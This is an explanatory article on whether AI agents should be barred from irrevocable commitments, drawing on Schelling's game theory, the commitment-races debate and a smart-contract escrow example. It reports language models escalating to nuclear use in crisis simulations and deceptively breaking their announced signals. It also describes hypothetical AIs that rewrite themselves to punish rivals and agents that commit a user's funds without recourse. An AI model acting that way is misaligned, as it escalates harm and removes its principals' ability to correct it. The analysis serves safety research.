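# Restricting AI agents from making irrevocable commitments

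## What a commitment is and when it can be revoked

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person or organisation, its principal, and chooses many of the steps itself. As agents take on buying, selling and negotiating, they will meet agents whose principals want something different, and each side will want to know how far it can rely on what the other's agent announces. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect incentives to build agents that can bind themselves, since this often makes a deal possible. They call the ability dual-use because an agent that can make believable promises may also be able to make believable threats. Some researchers worry that agents might rush to bind themselves before their rivals do and end up with clashing threats that nobody can withdraw. One response is to restrict agents' ability to bind themselves.

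The vocabulary for discussing such a restriction comes largely from *An Essay on Bargaining* by the economist Schelling (1956), who had wage talks, tariff negotiations and the threat of massive retaliation in mind.

A commitment is an act that removes one of the actor's later options or makes it less attractive. A statement of intent that does neither is only a forecast. A commitment device is whatever makes the commitment hold, such as a contract, a deposit, program code or a changed goal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) distinguishes "soft" devices, which change the actor's incentives, for instance by attaching a penalty to backing out, from "hard" devices, which remove the option altogether, as when an invading army burns its boats.

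A commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will carry it out. In a game of chicken, a driver whose brakes have failed can no longer stop, but gains no credibility from this if the opponent hasn't noticed. A good bluffer can make others believe in a commitment that doesn't exist.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses "commitment ability" broadly, for whatever lets others accurately predict what an agent will do. A perfectly legible agent would therefore have plenty of it without giving up any options. A restriction is better served by a narrower sense, in which a commitment is an act by which an agent binds itself, because a rule can forbid such acts, while it is hard to see how one could forbid an agent to be predictable.

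### Why giving up an option can win

Schelling's central observation is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows how much the buyer values the house, so he won't believe him if he says $16,000 is his limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller is shown the bet, he can either take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer comes out ahead even though the bet made some of his own outcomes worse and none of them better.

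The tactic works only if the seller learns of the bet, understands it, and has not already committed to $19,000. Schelling also thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have any simple, universal way of committing themselves. Most of the methods he knew of were ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally available.

The game of chicken shows the same point with illustrative numbers. Two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other on a narrow road, and each can Swerve or Dare. A driver who Swerves gets −20, whatever the other does. A driver who Dares gets 10 if the other Swerves, but if both Dare, they crash and each gets −100. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

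| | B Swerves | B Dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A Swerves** | −20, −20 | −20, 10 |
| **A Dares** | 10, −20 | −100, −100 |

Neither driver has a choice that is best whatever the other does. If the other driver Swerves, it is better to Dare (10 rather than −20), and if the other driver Dares, it is better to Swerve (−20 rather than −100). So there are two outcomes in which neither driver would do better by changing only their own choice, one in A's favour and one in B's. The payoffs in the table don't determine which of the two will happen.

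In Leskelä's illustration of a commitment mechanism, A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of B. A can no longer Swerve, so that row of the payoff table is gone. B can no longer hope that A will give way, and must either Dare and get −100 or Swerve and get −20. B therefore Swerves, and A gets 10. Schelling borrows a phrase from accident law to describe this, saying that the committed driver leaves the other driver the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash.

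A's commitment can work even if B is not certain that A will Dare. If B thinks that A will Dare with probability *p*, then Daring is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, to B. That falls below −20, so that B does better to give way, once *p* exceeds 3/11, or about 27 per cent. A commitment therefore works if it raises B's estimate above that threshold, and has no effect if B never notices it. The danger for A is that B has thrown out the steering wheel at the same moment, in which case both get −100 and neither can prevent it. Schelling describes the same accident among people who bargain by post, when each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives.

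### Threats, promises and conditions

Throwing out the steering wheel in a game of Chicken is an unconditional commitment, because player A will Dare whatever player B does. The content of a conditional commitment depends on what others do or have committed to. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) explains that an unconditional commitment has the same effect as moving first, while a conditional commitment lets the other side move first but fixes one's response in advance.

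A threat is a conditional commitment to do something that would hurt the other side and that the threatener would also rather not do when the time came. In Schelling's usage, a householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway, whereas if he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. The threatener has to act only if the threat fails, and by then it can no longer achieve its purpose, so the commitment is the only remaining reason to do the harm. Both sides then have an interest in undoing the commitment, as Schelling notes, but they may fail because different ways of undoing it favour different sides.

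A promise is made in the other party's favour, and that party can normally insist on it or release the person who made it. Schelling points out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, which is useful to them because few would lend money to a company that no court could hold to its debts. He also imagines a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go and a prisoner who would gladly keep quiet afterwards, both looking for a way to make the silence binding. Threats and promises often depend on each other. In Schelling's account, the threat of relentless pursuit will not bring a spy in unless spies who come forward are promised immunity.

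Conditions can make a commitment more powerful. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would rather that neither cheat than that both do. If one player commits to cooperating no matter what, the other still does better by cheating. But if the player commits to cooperating if and only if the other does, Dafoe and colleagues observe, the other has a reason to cooperate too. They add that such commitments are usually much harder for a single party to construct, probably because they tie that party to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

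Two other terms can apply to any of these. A precommitment is a commitment that someone makes before a dispute or negotiation to shape what others do in it. Self-binding is when an agent limits its own later choices, rather than having a principal or a court limit them.

### Who can revoke it, at what cost, and until when

A commitment is revocable if someone on the committing side who is entitled to cancel it can still do so without unbearable losses, and irrevocable if nobody on that side can. Many cases fall somewhere in between, depending on who can revoke the commitment, what they would lose by revoking it, and how long they have to do so. Schelling does not list these three factors, but they matter repeatedly in his examples.

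Whether a commitment can be revoked depends partly on who has the power to cancel it. The bet on the house seems binding, but the seller could find the third party and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer. The bet works only if the third party stays out of the negotiation. In another version, the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to pay no more than $16,000. He cannot go higher, but the board could let him. Similarly, if an AI agent cannot cancel a commitment but its principal can, the commitment is still revocable.

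The board also shows why timing matters. Schelling supposes that the directors cannot meet again for several months. They have the formal power to change their instructions, but they cannot use it while the sale is open, so the seller faces what amounts to an irrevocable limit. A speeding driver is in a similar position but has much less time, because braking can prevent a collision only until the stopping distance exceeds the gap ahead.

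Cost is the hardest of the three to define, but the game of chicken can illustrate it. Suppose A keeps the steering wheel but leaves a deposit with a third party, which A forfeits by Swerving. If B Dares and the deposit is 50, Swerving leaves A with −70, which is still better than the −100 from a crash. B can work out that A will Swerve. With a deposit of 90, Swerving would leave A with −110, which is worse than the crash, so B has to treat A as though the wheel were gone. The threshold is 80, above which A can't bear the cost of revoking. Schelling does the same calculation with a different payoff table, in which a commitment fails unless the penalty for breaking it exceeds 2. Whether a cost is "bearable" therefore depends on what the actor stands to lose by going through with the commitment, so the same deposit may be enough to bind an actor in one dispute but not in another.

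A spoken promise is near the revocable end. The speaker can go back on it at any time before it falls due, and the penalty is the damage to their reputation. There may be no damage if nobody else heard the promise and the speaker and listener will never meet again, but the penalty can also be severe enough to make a spoken commitment about as firm as the bet. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members to expect $2 while management is likely to offer $1.60, until the officials would lose their posts if they settled for less.

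A contract with a cancellation fee specifies who may cancel, how much they must pay, and by what date. As with a deposit, whether the contract is revocable in practice depends on the size of the fee. A fee of 5 per cent leaves most buyers free to cancel, but a fee larger than anything they could lose by going through with the contract does not.

Someone can also lock funds in a program nobody can alter, such as a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that moves assets by fixed rules when its conditions are met). Unless those rules already contain a way out, nobody can revoke the commitment once the money is in, even by paying for a release or if both sides want to cancel. Unlike the seller of the house, the person who locked the funds has no third party to look for.

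### Irrevocable commitments and irreversible acts

An irrevocable commitment restricts what an agent can do later, which an irreversible act need not do. An agent that deletes a file with no backup cannot recover it, but is usually as free as before in its dealings with others. If the agent instead promises, with no way to withdraw, to deliver goods next year, it is bound for a year even though it has destroyed nothing.

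Commitments and irreversible actions do overlap. Schelling remarks that someone with no legal means of committing himself can get the same effect through an irreversible manoeuvre, such as a smoker setting off on a holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that taking a hard-to-reverse action may be the most common unconditional commitment a single party makes. Even deletion can be a commitment, since an agent that erases a client's confidential data can no longer leak or sell it, and a client who can verify the erasure can count on that. An act is a commitment because of the later choice it closes off, which is a separate matter from whether anyone can restore the file. A rule that requires an agent to ask before deleting things would cover few of the commitments described above.

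### The restriction

The restriction has three parts:

1. An AI agent keeps its commitments revocable.
2. It does not bind itself through code or through changes to itself.
3. It leaves binding precommitments to humans.

An agent playing chicken under these terms could announce that it will Dare, and its principal could back the announcement with a deposit of 50, but a deposit of 90 would break the rule. The agent could not throw out the steering wheel, since that choice is reserved for a person. Nor could it hand the decision to a program that Dares automatically, or rewrite its own goals until it preferred a crash to giving way.

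A commitment can be self-binding through code and still be revocable, as when a program restricts the agent's later choices but the principal can switch it off. A commitment can also be irrevocable without any code, such as a paper contract with a ruinous penalty.

The three-part wording is a synthesis and doesn't come from any single source. The nearest published ideas are two research directions that Hammond and colleagues propose. The first, on keeping humans in the loop, is to specify the domains in which AI systems may make commitments and the kinds of commitment they may make there. The second, on limiting commitment power, is to develop systems that can keep commitments as circumstances change without becoming too rigid, perhaps by renegotiating them fairly when necessary. Both are suggestions to researchers and don't bind any developer.

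## Why agents might rush into commitments that clash

Restricting AI agents from making irrevocable commitments is worthwhile only if they would otherwise make bad ones. The best-known argument that they might is a forum post, Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Kokotajlo labelled it "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", but people who share the worry and people who reject it both still use its terms.

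Kokotajlo's argument is about consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose their actions entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. If someone deliberately leaves such an agent with only bad options, it picks the least bad one. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they give in to credible threats, since once a threat is in place, giving in has better expected consequences than resisting.

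Reputation usually keeps both tendencies in check. Even a coward in this sense won't give in to a bully if that means the bully comes back every day. But in some disputes, the stakes are too high or the effects on reputation too weak for reputation to help. Kokotajlo adds that the advantage of committing first can survive even when the parties meet repeatedly. He cites the folk theorem, a family of game theory results showing that repeated play can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones.

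Suppose two agents of this kind play chicken. The first to throw out the steering wheel gets 10 and the other gets −20, so being first rather than second is worth 30. Agents dividing a resource have the same incentive to hurry, because whoever first commits to taking a large share leaves the other to choose between the remainder and a fight. The likely victim of a threat has just as much reason to hurry, because if it credibly commits early enough to never giving in, the threatener has nothing to gain.

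An agent would also like to learn and think more before it commits, and Kokotajlo accepts that it will weigh this against the advantage of being early. But he argues that this advantage leads the agent to commit sooner, when it knows less than it should. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to leave it to grow. Both do well if they leave it for a long time, but each has a reason to take it just before the other would.

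### What "first" means

In Kokotajlo's account, which agent commits "first" depends on what the agents have learned about each other, not on clock time. Each agent learns on its own timeline, and a consequentialist accommodates the commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. Suppose B signs a binding demand on Monday and A signs one on Friday. If B had studied A's program and worked out by Sunday what A was going to sign, B would have accommodated A's demand when writing its own. A would then have committed first in Kokotajlo's sense, even though B signed four days earlier.

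Oddly, this means an agent may prefer not to know things about its rival. A driver who sees the other's steering wheel fly out of the window has to Swerve, while a driver who isn't looking may still Dare. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), explains that an agent that waits to learn the other side's demand before making its own has lost the chance to influence that demand.

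On this view even thinking can be risky, because an agent that thinks hard enough about a rival may work out what the rival has committed to. Kokotajlo believes the pressure is greatest in acausal bargaining, where the parties never communicate and each decides by modelling how the other reasons. Bluffing is impossible there, because the others are in effect reading the agent's thoughts, and the agent is under constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer. Whether anything like acausal bargaining will ever happen is an open question, and Kokotajlo says his worry is greater if it does. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, and applies even to two trading agents that can inspect each other's code, or just each other's past behaviour.

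### Locking in without knowing

The race described so far has a winner, but it ends in disaster if two agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments and the commitments can't both be carried out. This can happen even if neither agent is in a hurry or knows that the other exists.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist, and heavily punish, anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and end up in all-out war.

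The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard rules for a fair division. The first picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The second gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but it is easy to construct a case where the two rules give different divisions. Suppose A and B have 100 units of computing power to share, each unit is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and B has no use for more than 50. If there is no deal, both get nothing.

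Under the Nash rule, each side gets 50 units, because the product of their gains keeps rising until B has all it can use. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A gets about 67 units and B about 33, which gives each two thirds of the most it could have had (100 for A and 50 for B). Suppose A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash. A asks for 67 units, which B regards as bullying because it is more than 50, and B asks for 50, which A regards as bullying because it is more than 33. Both rules are respectable and neither AI is trying to exploit the other, but each has bound itself to punish the other for a request the other considers fair.

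Both AIs in this story committed for defensive reasons, so building agents that aren't greedy may not be enough to prevent clashes. To avoid the clash, each agent would have needed to know how its future opponents understood fairness, but it committed before it could find out.

A more recent example comes from a research agenda published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), an organisation that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. In the example, two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60 per cent of it. Neither AI can verify that the other has done this until some time afterwards. Both may therefore lock in their demands before either sees what the other has done, and the demands can't both be met because they add up to 120 per cent.

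Each AI could try to avoid a clash by adding a clause that cancels its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But CLR points out that an AI might be afraid to add this clause, because a rival that knew about it could make a high demand and wait for the cancellation.

### Putting numbers on it

The game of chicken can illustrate how the verification delay and the hurry interact, though the payoffs are made up and don't estimate how real agents would behave. With the same payoffs as before (−20 for Swerving, 10 for Daring when the other Swerves, −100 for a crash), Daring is better than Swerving only if the other driver Dares with a probability below 3/11.

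Suppose each driver picks a random moment within a period of length *L* to throw out their steering wheel, but Swerves instead if they have already seen the other do it. Each driver sees that the other's wheel is gone only after a delay *d*. If the two moments are more than *d* apart, the later driver sees this in time and Swerves, so one gets 10 and the other −20, an average of −5. If they are less than *d* apart, both drivers throw out their wheels without knowing that the other has committed, and they crash.

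Two random moments in the period are at least *d* apart with probability (1 − *d*/*L*)². So the probability that both drivers commit without seeing the other's commitment is 2(*d*/*L*) − (*d*/*L*)².

| *d*/*L* | Both lock in blind | Average payoff per driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 10% | about −14 |
| 0.1 | 19% | about −23 |
| 0.2 | 36% | about −39 |

If both drivers Swerved, each would get −20. When the delay is a tenth of the period, they do worse than that on average, even though four out of five meetings end without a crash. They break even when the delay is a little over 8 per cent of the period. Halving *L* while the delay stays the same moves them from the second row of the table to the third.

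The period shrinks because each driver gains by moving earlier. With *d*/*L* at 0.1, suppose A throws out the wheel at the very start while B still picks a random moment. A then crashes only if B acts within the first tenth of the period, so A's average payoff is 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 10 = −1. That is much better than the −23 A gets when both pick at random, and B can work this out too. Against an opponent who picks at random, going at the very start is better than waiting and Swerving as long as *d*/*L* is below 3/11, the same threshold as before. If both drivers pick at random at that threshold, they lock in blind about 47 per cent of the time and get about −50 on average.

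This illustration makes things look worse than they need be, because it assumes that both drivers are determined to race. If they judged each other correctly, they would hold back. Suppose they choose once, at the same moment, and each Dares with probability 3/11. Then neither could gain by changing, they would crash about 7 per cent of the time, and each would get −20 on average, no worse than if both always Swerved. Heavy losses require at least one driver to be wrong about the other. A driver who thinks the other has a 10 per cent chance of Daring expects −1 from Daring and −20 from Swerving, and so Dares. If both drivers think this, they will crash.

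### Updatelessness as a commitment

An agent can commit itself through the way it makes decisions, without signing a contract, paying a deposit or throwing out a steering wheel. An agent is updateless if it follows the plan that looked best beforehand, whatever it learns later. An ordinary driver who sees that the other's wheel is gone will Swerve. An updateless driver follows the plan that looked best before it knew anything about this opponent. That plan may be to Dare even when the other's wheel is gone, because opponents who foresee it have no reason to throw the wheel out. If this opponent has thrown it out anyway, the updateless driver Dares and both crash.

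A plan of this kind covers every situation the agent might meet. Kokotajlo writes that becoming updateless "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once". With one change to how it makes decisions, the agent settles its response to every future threat or offer, including those from agents that don't exist yet. Consequentialists have a strong incentive to make this change as soon as possible, just as they do with other commitments. But no real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how much game theory to think through before making the change. If it stops too soon, the mistake affects all of its commitments.

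Whether this counts as committing is partly a matter of definition. Some people have argued that an updateless agent doesn't need commitments in the usual sense. CLR leaves that question open and treats the resolution to decide this way as a commitment in itself. That seems right here, since the resolution, if it holds, rules out later choices just as a deposit or a contract does. A rule that covered only contracts and smart contracts would therefore miss what may be the most far-reaching commitment an agent can make.

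When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless, and he writes that he is now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything then. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have made any commitment she liked and had others believe it.

DiGiovanni thinks people often confuse two ways an updateless agent's plan could go wrong. One is that the plan might be foolish because the agent overlooked something, such as another impartial way to divide the resource. A more flexible version of updatelessness, in which the agent does whatever a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to, could fix this. But the agent would have to be able to decide this way and convince others that it does, which DiGiovanni calls big assumptions.

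Even if they hold, the agents can clash. Each refuses to let its demand depend on the other's demand, because that information would weaken its position. This more or less returns them to a game of chicken with simultaneous moves, where each is more inclined to Dare the more it expects the other to Swerve. If they started with different expectations, being wise about their own plans doesn't guarantee that those plans will be compatible.

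### Would capable agents see the trap?

Kokotajlo argues that because agents are under pressure to commit early, they may make their most important commitments before they are wise enough to make them well. This is his reply to the objection that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would notice the problem, as human readers do, and commit to something more sensible. He adds that even an agent wiser than people at that point may make mistakes that nobody has anticipated. Another objection is that an AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments of the form "do this now, before it's too late", and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it.

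A related objection is that intelligent agents should find a deal instead of fighting, because fighting is wasteful and some deal would always have left both sides better off. DiGiovanni answers that a choice can be the best one given what an agent knew when it made it, and still turn out badly for everyone. The driver who put the other's chance of Daring at 10 per cent was in this position. There is also more than one deal that beats fighting. Two agents might split the resource according to each side's chance of winning a war, but if the war would be destructive enough, a deal that gives nearly everything to one of them is also better for both than fighting, so each can insist on the deal it prefers.

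DiGiovanni thinks that people who expect capable AIs to cooperate are often picturing the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, the players agree on which outcome they would like to reach together, and they can reach it by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does. In chicken, they disagree about which outcome to aim for. Greater capability helps with problems like the prisoner's dilemma because it gives agents better ways to make and check conditional commitments. It is less clear that it helps with problems like chicken, where the obstacle is another agent whose capabilities may be growing too.

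Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI can make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, whereas hardly anyone can commit to something for life at will, and that an AI may find it much easier to make others believe its commitment. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against, or may care less about their reputation because they don't expect to live among other powerful agents who would punish weakness. And people do make brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, especially where there is no authority above them. The human record may be a poor guide for these reasons, but they don't establish how much worse AIs would do. Agents would also be able to alter their code and make their commitments more believable only if somebody gave them those abilities or failed to withhold them.

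#### Refusing to reward threats

A better objection is that an agent can remove the incentive to race if its rivals know it won't reward racing. DiGiovanni calls a common form of this the Fair Policy. The agent binds itself to asking for a fair share, and the more unfair a rival's demand is, the more likely the agent is to reject it. Suppose a rival demands 60 per cent of a resource and the agent considers 50 per cent fair. If the agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the rival gets slightly less than 50 per cent on average and would have done better to ask for half. In chicken, the agent can Dare with a probability slightly above 3/11 when the other driver has no steering wheel, so that driver gets slightly less than −20 on average. A rival that knows this gains nothing by throwing out the wheel, however early it does so.

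The Fair Policy works by influencing what the other side decides, so it fails if the other side has already decided. DiGiovanni considers overlooking this the most important misunderstanding he discusses, weighted by how common it is. The policy solves the whole problem only if almost every capable agent adopts it, or if the others choose their own policy in response to it. He sees no good reason to be confident of either. An agent that uses the policy refuses to adapt to others for fear of being exploited, and others may reason the same way. They may expect many agents to comply with an unconditional demand, and so lock in a high one without first checking who they are dealing with.

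Against a driver whose wheel is already gone, an agent that follows this policy and Dares 3/11 of the time gets about −42 on average, while one that always Swerves gets −20. The extra loss would be worthwhile if the policy deterred enough other drivers, but it can't deter this one.

Agents may also disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war because both were committed to punishing unfair demands. If all capable agents came to reason about bargaining in the same way, they might settle on the same idea of fairness, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would. The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent has had to bargain with, and different AIs may have learned from different opponents. Even two AIs that accept the same decision theory as an ideal could model a dispute differently or pay attention to different evidence.

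Still, the Fair Policy protects an agent from rivals that study it before they commit. If agents expect to meet many others that use the policy, committing to a high demand becomes a bad bet. So whether agents race to commit depends partly on what they expect of each other before they meet.

#### Solving it by not looking

The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents are under no real time pressure to commit. "ASI" is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. An agent loses its freedom to commit only when it reads the other agent's commitment, which in the post's setting means simulating that agent. It can therefore think for as long as it likes and commit before it runs the simulation.

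Both sides would then commit without knowing what the other had committed to, so the post adds a way to keep a clash from becoming a catastrophe. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each follows a fixed rule instead of going to war over the overlap. It destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each loss triggers a smaller one until both sides have 47 per cent, and only 6 per cent of the pie is lost.

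The same rule leaves much less of the pie when the demands are further apart. If each side demands 60 per cent, as in CLR's example, and destroys whatever the other takes above 40, each ends up with 20 per cent and 60 per cent of the pie is lost. At about 67 per cent each, nothing is left. According to the post, a large overlap would be costly, but its prediction that superintelligent agents will anticipate each other well enough to avoid one is close to assuming that the problem has been solved.

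Its author soon lost confidence in the argument. In notes added within days, the author first put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough for the other side to threaten it, and then reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent might do well to make an exception for opponents who locked in their ultimatum without knowing about the exception. Giving in to them does less harm than fighting, and the exception can't have encouraged them because they didn't know about it. But if enough agents make this exception, locking in an ultimatum early and in ignorance becomes a winning move, and agents may again race to commit first. The author still defends the claim that the scheme can keep a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

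The original version was about superintelligences that simulate each other across the universe and lose very little by waiting. But an agent bidding for a warehouse lease that will be gone by evening has a deadline whether or not it looks at what its rivals are doing.

The two sides of this dispute disagree less than their post titles suggest. Kokotajlo writes that disastrous commitments aren't necessarily the default outcome and that he isn't certain the problem is a big one. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only to the specific arguments people give for being sure of this. CLR thinks capable AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but that an early and hasty commitment could rule these out. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off. The two sides disagree largely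 about how much confidence to place in agents that will have to make some of these choices before they are fully capable.

### What language models do in simulated crises

There is little evidence about existing systems. The most relevant study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), which CLR's agenda calls Project Kahn and lists as a possible environment for testing how models bargain. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

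On every turn, both models simultaneously chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also signaled an intended action but was free to choose a different one. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

Threats usually failed. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions on the nuclear part of the ladder, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of limited nuclear use. At least one side reached that level in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or a withdrawal. The most accommodating action any of them took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices.

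GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other two models, but won six of its eight games with a deadline. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, the highest level it reached in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. This fits the idea that running out of time to act pushes agents into drastic moves, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. In one of those scenarios, the models were told that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation.

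The models also had to forecast each other's actions, because in chicken, whether to Dare depends on how likely the other player is to Dare. Their forecasts were often good, but 6 to 11 per cent of them, depending on the model, underestimated the opponent's action by 200 points or more. In one game, Claude led by 3.98 on turn 11 of 12, when a lead of 5 would have won outright. It took an earlier threat that GPT-5.2 hadn't carried out as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

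Payne also reports that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict rather than deterring it, but the evidence is too limited to establish a pattern. If the finding were reliable, it would suggest that making agents' commitments more believable could make things worse. However, it rests largely on three games, one per model, in which the model played against itself, and their results point in different directions. Claude against Claude, where mutual credibility was high, ended after 7 turns. GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2, where credibility was also high, lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Gemini against Gemini, where credibility was low, reached the nuclear part of the ladder on the first turn.

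The design of the game also encouraged escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side chose the higher rung, in proportion to the gap between them, and the models could see the results of earlier turns. Several scenarios included warnings that backing down would look weak or cause allies to defect. Payne suggests that the models may have made no concessions because of their training, or because they believed any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that they had little reason to concede under these rules.

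The study's main limitation for the question of commitment races is that no model could bind itself. Models could break their signals without penalty, and Claude regularly did so once the nuclear options were in play, usually by acting more aggressively than it had announced. According to the detailed description of a turn, the opponent saw a signal only after both sides had acted. The study therefore shows how these models handle threats and escalation under pressure, but not whether they would bind themselves if they could.

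Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of the findings, that the scenarios are a small sample, and that newer models will soon replace the ones he tested. He summarises two earlier studies with similar results. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario, and found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

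CLR plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. So far it reports only an informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

### How far the argument reaches

The kind of clash Kokotajlo describes can happen only if agents can bind themselves in ways that others will eventually believe, do so before they know enough about each other, and can't withdraw once they learn more. It is easy to imagine software agents in this position, even ones that are neither greedy nor stupid. This possibility justifies caution about letting agents make irrevocable commitments, particularly where the stakes are high and verification is slow.

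Keeping commitments revocable removes the last of these conditions. In the chicken illustration, both drivers could still back out in the 19 per cent of meetings where each commits without knowing whether the other has. However, agents would still want to commit first, and they could still make demands that clash. If the restriction binds only one driver, the other can still throw out the wheel and get the payoff of 10.

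The argument doesn't include an estimate of how often commitments would clash, and the experiments can't be used to make one because the models in them could threaten but not commit. The argument is also weaker against some kinds of commitment than others. An agent that binds itself to a deal after both sides have seen the terms runs little risk of a clash, and a promise to cooperate if the other side does is quite different from a blind demand for 60 per cent. Kokotajlo asked for much more thought about how to prevent such commitments before anyone builds an AI that can make them, but he didn't propose a ban.

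## How an AI agent can bind itself

To bind itself, an AI agent has to remove one of its own choices. It can do this with the devices people use, such as contracts and public promises, or with code. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, think code is likely to be more fruitful in the short term. It isn't clear how reliably agents built on language models will respond to the legal threats and social norms that work on people.

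### Smart contracts

An agent can bind itself with a smart contract by writing its terms as a program, putting the program on a blockchain and paying money into it. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single computer can alter the program or the balance. The other side can read the program before relying on it.

Escrow is a simple case. The buyer leaves the money with a third party, who pays the seller when the goods arrive. Here a program takes the third party's place. In this invented example, a buyer's agent orders a custom machine part for 10,000, and an oracle, a service that supplies a blockchain with outside data, reports the delivery.

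```
escrow WITH cancel
    hold 10,000 from buyer
    when oracle reports "delivered":   pay 10,000 to seller, stop
    when the date is after 30 June:    pay 10,000 to buyer, stop
    when principal calls cancel:       pay 10,000 to buyer, stop   # the difference

escrow WITHOUT cancel
    hold 10,000 from buyer
    when oracle reports "delivered":   pay 10,000 to seller, stop
    when the date is after 30 June:    pay 10,000 to buyer, stop
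```

The "cancel" line lets the buyer's principal take the money back at any time before the part arrives. Without it, neither the agent nor the principal can take the money back until after 30 June. The line with the date is a time lock, a rule that releases money only after a set time. Without either line, the money would be stuck permanently if the parcel were lost.

The supplier has good reason to insist on the second version. Suppose the part costs 6,000 to make and is worth only 2,000 to anyone else. Under the first version, the buyer could wait until the part is finished, cancel, and offer 3,000 for it. The supplier would do better to accept than to sell the part elsewhere, but would still lose 3,000. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

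In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), two language-model agents played a one-shot contracting game with a hold-up problem. An option contract, which gives one side the right to trade at a fixed price, protected the investment in every game if it excluded renegotiation and the price was in a suitable range. This protection requires a no-renegotiation clause that the parties can commit to, so a counterpart may want more assurance than the lack of a cancel function.

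An agent that can make binding commitments poses a risk to its principal. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that misunderstands its user's preferences and commits funds to a project the user doesn't support. A cancel function would let the user correct the mistake.

A smart contract can back a threat in the same way. An agent playing chicken could commit itself to Daring by locking up a large enough deposit, such as 90, in a contract that destroys the money if the agent Swerves and returns it otherwise.

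A smart contract without a cancel function may still be revocable. Some contracts have an owner who can pause them or replace their code, and that owner could add a cancel function later. The contract is irrevocable only if nobody on the committing side has such a power. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, reports that many organisations that run on smart contracts keep a human override, in the form of a security council that can overturn votes if it suspects fraud.

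### Data from outside the blockchain

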